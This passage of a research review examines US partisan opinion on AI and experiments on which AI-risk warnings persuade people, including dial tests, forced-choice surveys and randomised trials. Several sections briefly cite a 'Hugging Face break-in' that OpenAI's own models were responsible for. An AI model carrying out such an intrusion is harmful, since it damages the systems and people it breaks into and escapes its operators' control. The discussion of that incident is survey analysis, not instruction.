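The question's wording makes this plausible, because whether AI will "act in the public interest" depends partly on who controls it and what rules they set. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. A Democrat who trusts the EU but not the United States to regulate the same technology is judging the regulator.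 But Democrats may always have preferred European regulation, and Pew's figures don't include a comparison from before Trump returned to office.

For a time, party gaps were smaller when pollsters asked what AI would do rather than who would control it. Eom and colleagues found almost no gap in October 2025 when they asked how risky AI was for society. In January 2026, Republicans were only 4 points more likely than Democrats to tell YouGov that AI's effects would be positive. An explanation based on who holds power fits that pattern but not the much wider gap over "very serious" risks in September, which appeared with no change of president. Trump's attack on doomers may have contributed, or Democrats may have found the month's warnings more convincing.

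*Support for AI Development* found that Republicans overtook Democrats in support for AI around the 2024 election. Republicans may have been following Trump or reassured by having their party in charge. The timing doesn't distinguish these explanations, because Trump took office and allied himself with AI companies at about the same time. A Democratic president who welcomed AI companies wouldn't distinguish them either, since both predict that Democrats would become more confident in AI. Under a Democratic president who attacked the companies, Democrats would lose confidence in AI if they follow their leader, but gain it if having their party in charge reassures them.

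Age is a third possible explanation. Axios notes that younger voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. According to Pew, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 and changed little on average among older adults. But age can explain only a small part of the reversal. If under-30s made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, and their opinion moved 16 points away from everyone else's, the parties would drift apart by 0.10 × 16, or 1.6 points, compared with the 23-point shift in their relative positions on confidence.

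### Strict rules with or without confidence

The parties stayed close on regulation even as they changed places on confidence. In August 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks. Among all adults, 59% agreed, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Republicans evidently don't see confidence in AI as a reason to leave it unregulated. Since 56% of them had confidence and 57% wanted strict regulation, at least 13% held both views (56 + 57 − 100). A person may be confident that AI will serve the public because they expect the government to supervise it.

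Other polls confirm that most Republicans want rules, though not always strict ones. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), a Politico article from May, reported that only 13% of Trump voters said the federal government should stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow. In a probability sample, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

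In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% of people supported independent safety standards, which is too many for a majority of either party to have been opposed. If Republicans are 30% of the public and everyone else was in favour, 16 of the 86 points must still have come from Republicans, which is more than half of all Republicans.

Voters were less enthusiastic about Trump's attempt to limit state laws. Tech Oversight's *TOP MC Trump Relationship to Big Tech topline* (2026) reports that 57% thought states should be able to pass their own AI laws, while 24% thought they should be prohibited. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, but its question included the companies' main argument, that they would face a patchwork of regulations.

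The parties disagree more when the choice is between pausing AI development and continuing it. In the Politico poll, Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) links the difference to competition with China, because Trump voters were especially likely to want the United States to keep its lead.

However, Republicans don't always put competition with China first. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with little regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Among Republicans, 48% said light regulation was the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats. The two polls were six months apart, and a pause would concede more to China than regulation would. A Republican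 could reasonably accept strict safety rules but oppose a pause while Chinese companies kept working.

### A gap that mostly changed direction

Democrats were 11 points ahead in confidence in 2024 and Republicans were 12 points ahead in 2026, so the reversal is hardly an example of polarisation in the sense of a widening gap between groups. The two polls of voters on AI's threat to humanity also found 10-point gaps in opposite directions. On Pew's measure of concern, the gap shrank from 13 points to 1. The partisan gap did widen on OpenAI's reputation, and the gap between liberals and conservatives on AI ending humanity grew from 3 points to 17.

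Even where a party gap exists, party may explain little about individuals' views. An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. All the demographic traits in its model together explained only 8% of the variation between people, so most of the disagreement was among people of similar background. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Democrats did, but described the divide as smaller than on most other issues.

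Polarisation can also mean hostility between the two sides, which none of these polls measured. Pollsters asked people about AI, not about each other, so the results can't show whether a Democrat who distrusts AI thinks worse of a Republican for liking it.

Neither party has a clear advantage in voters' trust on AI. In a September poll by The New York Times and Siena, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Rothschild reports that Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. In the Fox News poll in April, 51% of voters had preferred Democrats on AI and 46% had preferred Republicans.

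Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry* that neither party was willing to exploit the widespread mistrust of AI companies before the midterm elections. By October some Democrats, such as Chris Murphy, were trying to. If the rest of the party's leaders join him in campaigning against the industry, Democratic voters will have a cue from their own party, and the gap between the parties could start to widen.

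## Tests of what makes a warning persuasive

Politicians and campaigners who want to warn voters about AI have to choose what to say and whom to quote. Polls are little help, because the people polled have already heard the speaker, the argument and the month's news together. A message test tries to separate these influences by showing people particular messages and recording how they respond. The most reliable tests assign people to messages at random, but the test that deals most directly with AI company leaders' warnings did not.

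### Three executives replaced by a break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and mid-August. The firm tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part.

The script moved from present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to possible catastrophes and then to proposals for regulation. The July version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophe seriously, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like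 fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

It is tempting to conclude that incidents persuade people and executives don't. But Engagious tried only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Script without the break-in | Script with the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Cites Musk, Altman and Amodei | July | Not tested |
| Cites none of them | Not tested | August |

Cutting the names may have helped even without a new story, if they were putting conservatives off, or the break-in may have made all the difference, in which case the names could have stayed. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script admitted that the dangers sounded like Hollywood, which may have answered an objection before anyone raised it.

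Engagious does not report the groups' sizes or scores. It did not assign people to the two rounds at random, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade. People in a focus group also hear each other's reactions, and one horrified participant can influence the rest.

The July findings also showed that people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners for such rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could kill them. The August script's list of measures included a "kill switch" and compulsory reporting of incidents. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and liked specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

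Engagious also tested an optimistic script. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, though an AI company might have written a more persuasive script.

### Extinction against jobs and children

Campaigners can also choose which danger to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports an online survey of 1,063 Americans, conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety.

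The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

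This method stops people from calling everything compelling. But each question has one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero, and some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. A single message can also distort a theme's score. One about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which was otherwise zero.

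The researchers offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail:

1. Reminders of death make people defensive. According to terror management theory, they protect themselves by clinging to what they already believe and dismissing the message.
2. People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three, so a forecast based on such growth feels unrealistic.
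3. People respond more to things they can connect with their own lives. Most adults have had a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The survey recorded which messages did best but not why, so these explanations come from older research in psychology. The third explanation fits the results best. If reminders of death were the main problem, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too. People also seem able to engage with a death they can picture, since focus group participants discussing children repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots.

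A later British trial had a similar result for extinction. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, written partly by the research group Social Change Lab, describes the group's randomised test of 11 arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum essay, adds that the participants were British adults and the trial ran in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, arguments about environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

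The jobs theme did much worse than in the American test, but that test had no environmental theme competing with it. A finding from the American focus groups may also help explain the result. People cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they rarely saw the danger as a political matter.

The top score on the British index is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the results, so a wide gap on the index could reflect a small gap in willingness to act. More than a quarter of all participants in the trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure isn't broken down by argument. Anger was more strongly correlated with willingness to act than fear was, but the researchers didn't assign anger at random, and people who are ready to act may already be angrier.

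Social Change Lab warned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment might not mobilise anyone outside it. To address this concern, the forum essay cites real events. About 300 people came to the campaign group PauseAI's biggest protest, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

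### Would extinction still come last?

Both tests came before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. If extinction warnings fail because people have nothing to compare them with, those events could have made the warnings more persuasive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* similarly suggests that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War.

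But an event can't help people picture a danger if they haven't heard of it, and most of Engagious' participants knew nothing about the break-in weeks after it happened. Far more people heard about Coxon, but he made a forecast rather than reporting a new incident. Extinction warnings could also have become more persuasive and still come last, because a forced choice only measures how messages compare with each other, and fear for jobs has grown too.

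Nobody seems to have repeated the forced-choice test since the summer. Among Americans, warnings about jobs and children probably still rank above warnings about extinction, but it is less certain that extinction would still rank below inequality and mental health.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares tried to measure whether people changed their minds, which a ranking of messages doesn't show, at their Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

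Before and after, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

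People who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

It makes sense that newcomers would have less settled views, but 60% of 15 is nine people, and the fall among experts comes from two. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone who found the talk eye-opening may have decided in hindsight that they had known very little.

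The audience chose to attend, which limits how far the result applies to other people. People who spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are at least willing to consider its argument. Their median estimate beforehand was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Someone who would never attend such a talk might find it irritating. Most people who see a warning on social media are more like that person, because they didn't go looking for the warning.

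People also chose whether to answer the surveys. About 180 attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those didn't answer the second. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the mean rise falls from 6.4 points to 4.4 (6.4 × 89 ÷ 129). There was no comparison group. Although the survey was anonymous, people who had just listened to Soares could easily guess which answer he hoped for.

An earlier study had a less self-selected audience. Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of threats to humanity, reports in *Paper Summary* that it showed articles or videos to 500 Americans and Dutch people recruited through Prolific. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The rise is close to the one at Harvard, so people don't have to seek out the subject to be moved by it. But this study also had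 no comparison group, and participants answered the same question twice within minutes, which made the study's purpose fairly obvious.

Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. A CNN clip that mentioned Stephen Hawking did especially well, and one reader of the study attributed this to his reputation. Another pointed out that most of the clip was an interview with a much less famous man, the documentary maker James Barrat, and that an article mainly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. Because the clip and the article differed in speaker, length, format and content, the study can't show whether Hawking's reputation made the clip more persuasive.

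### Arguments, objections and tone

Written arguments on their own seem to have less effect. In the main survey for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts gave each of 500 Americans one of eleven short arguments. Afterwards, 20% raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar catastrophe, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

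One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which was only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates but third when people rated how compelling the arguments were. This casts some doubt on *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which relied on people's judgement of what was compelling.

In an earlier, smaller round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. People who read a warning on X see objections directly underneath, so tests that leave out objections may exaggerate how persuasive a warning will be there.

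The argument from expert opinion did worst, possibly because it gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts see, while half the respondents had started at 11% or higher. One reader suggested that people had simply moved towards the experts' number. That would mean they trusted the experts, so the result may not count against warnings that rely on famous signatories. Only about 45 people saw each argument, so chance could also explain much of the ranking.

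Tone makes some difference. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceptions of risk most. Of its readers, 9% rated the risk of an AI catastrophe "extremely high", compared with 2% of people who read nothing.

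Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for regulating AI, with no significant difference between them, but the frightening one increased support for a pause the most. The study used only one article for each tone, so something else about the writing might explain the differences. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

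### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics such as Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

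Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed only in content. The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
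|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Whether AI could cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| How likely immediate harm is within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious immediate harm would be | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. If the headlines also distracted people, the numbers in the other three rows should be negative, but only one is. That fall of 0.42 narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The June results suggest a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so serious distraction is unlikely.

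Extinction headlines may even have made people more worried about immediate harms in the February experiment, although the June evidence for this is weak. Every group in June rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

These results are evidence against the claim that frightened people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. They don't show whether concern about extinction takes up time and money in parliaments and newsrooms. A committee could spend its only hearing on superintelligence even if voters worry about deepfakes as much as ever. The participants also read a few headlines in one sitting, which is very different from a year of news coverage.

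### A scientist or a journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the content and the source of messages shown to 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, while others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text came in two versions, one citing a scientist's work and the other a news article.

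Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. Compared with people who had read nothing, their ratings changed as follows:

| Text | Citing a scientist | Citing the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content moved opinion by 20 to 30 points, while the source made a difference of at most 2 points. The source clearly mattered for only one question in the study, about whether people would prefer a fridge with AI. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be chance.

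The text about electricity also increased pessimism about AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points. A warning about a present harm can therefore worsen people's overall view of AI, which may interest campaigners who prefer not to start with the risk of extinction.

The gap in trust between sources was much smaller in this experiment than in the one at Yale in 1951, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. At Yale, trusted names were 16.4 points more persuasive than distrusted ones, and the gap in trust between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* was 93 points. If persuasion rises in proportion to trust, two sources 10 points apart would differ by less than 2 points in persuasion (16.4 × 10 ÷ 93). Brodeur and colleagues compared two sources that many readers would find respectable, neither of which sells AI, so their result is weak evidence of what would happen if the sources were Elon Musk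 and Geoffrey Hinton.

### When the speaker matters

These results fit the idea that who is speaking matters most when the speaker gives no argument. Engagious' July script based its case for fearing catastrophe on the word of three executives, while the texts about energy gave figures.

Facts still need a source that people believe. The Hugging Face story may have convinced people partly because OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible, which companies are normally reluctant to do. In Bonomi's experiment on a trade treaty, even a complete argument lost much of its force when readers disagreed with the speaker about abortion. Content seems to outweigh the speaker when people regard him as neutral, but less so when they see him as an opponent.

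Whether a warning counts as persuasive also depends on what the researchers measured. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction warnings made catastrophe seem more plausible, while Social Change Lab found that they did little to make people act. Both can be true, because someone can accept that AI might kill everyone but see nothing useful to do about it, whereas a petition against a nearby data centre has an obvious purpose.

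### An experiment that could settle it

To separate the speaker from the content, researchers could start by filling in the two combinations that Engagious left out. They would randomly assign people to a warning with or without the executives' names, and with or without the break-in. Then they could calculate:

extra effect of the break-in when executives tell it = (break-in, named − no break-in, named) − (break-in, unnamed − no break-in, unnamed)

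A result near zero would mean that the incident makes a warning more persuasive by the same amount, whoever gives it. A positive result would mean that it helps distrusted speakers most, because it gives listeners something to rely on besides the speaker's word. A negative result would suggest that a distrusted speaker's name weakens the incident's effect.

Such a comparison needs many people, because chance affects the results in all four groups. Researchers would need about 780 people per version, or roughly 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 10 percentage points. For an extra effect of 5 points, they would need about 12,500 in all, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Testing conservatives and liberals separately would double either total. Adding a version that names Hinton would show whether people object to executives in particular or to famous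 names in general.

The sample should also be better than most of those above. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) show that this is feasible in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, a randomised experiment on 1,491 members of an American probability panel in which 70% of those invited took part. They studied news of scientific advances, which people trusted less when the advance involved AI.

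Researchers should ask participants separately how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much it worries them and where it ranks among their priorities. They should then offer participants a real petition to sign. They could show half the participants hostile replies beneath the warning, as would appear on X. Everyone should answer again a month later, since the Yale students' preference for trusted sources disappeared after four weeks.
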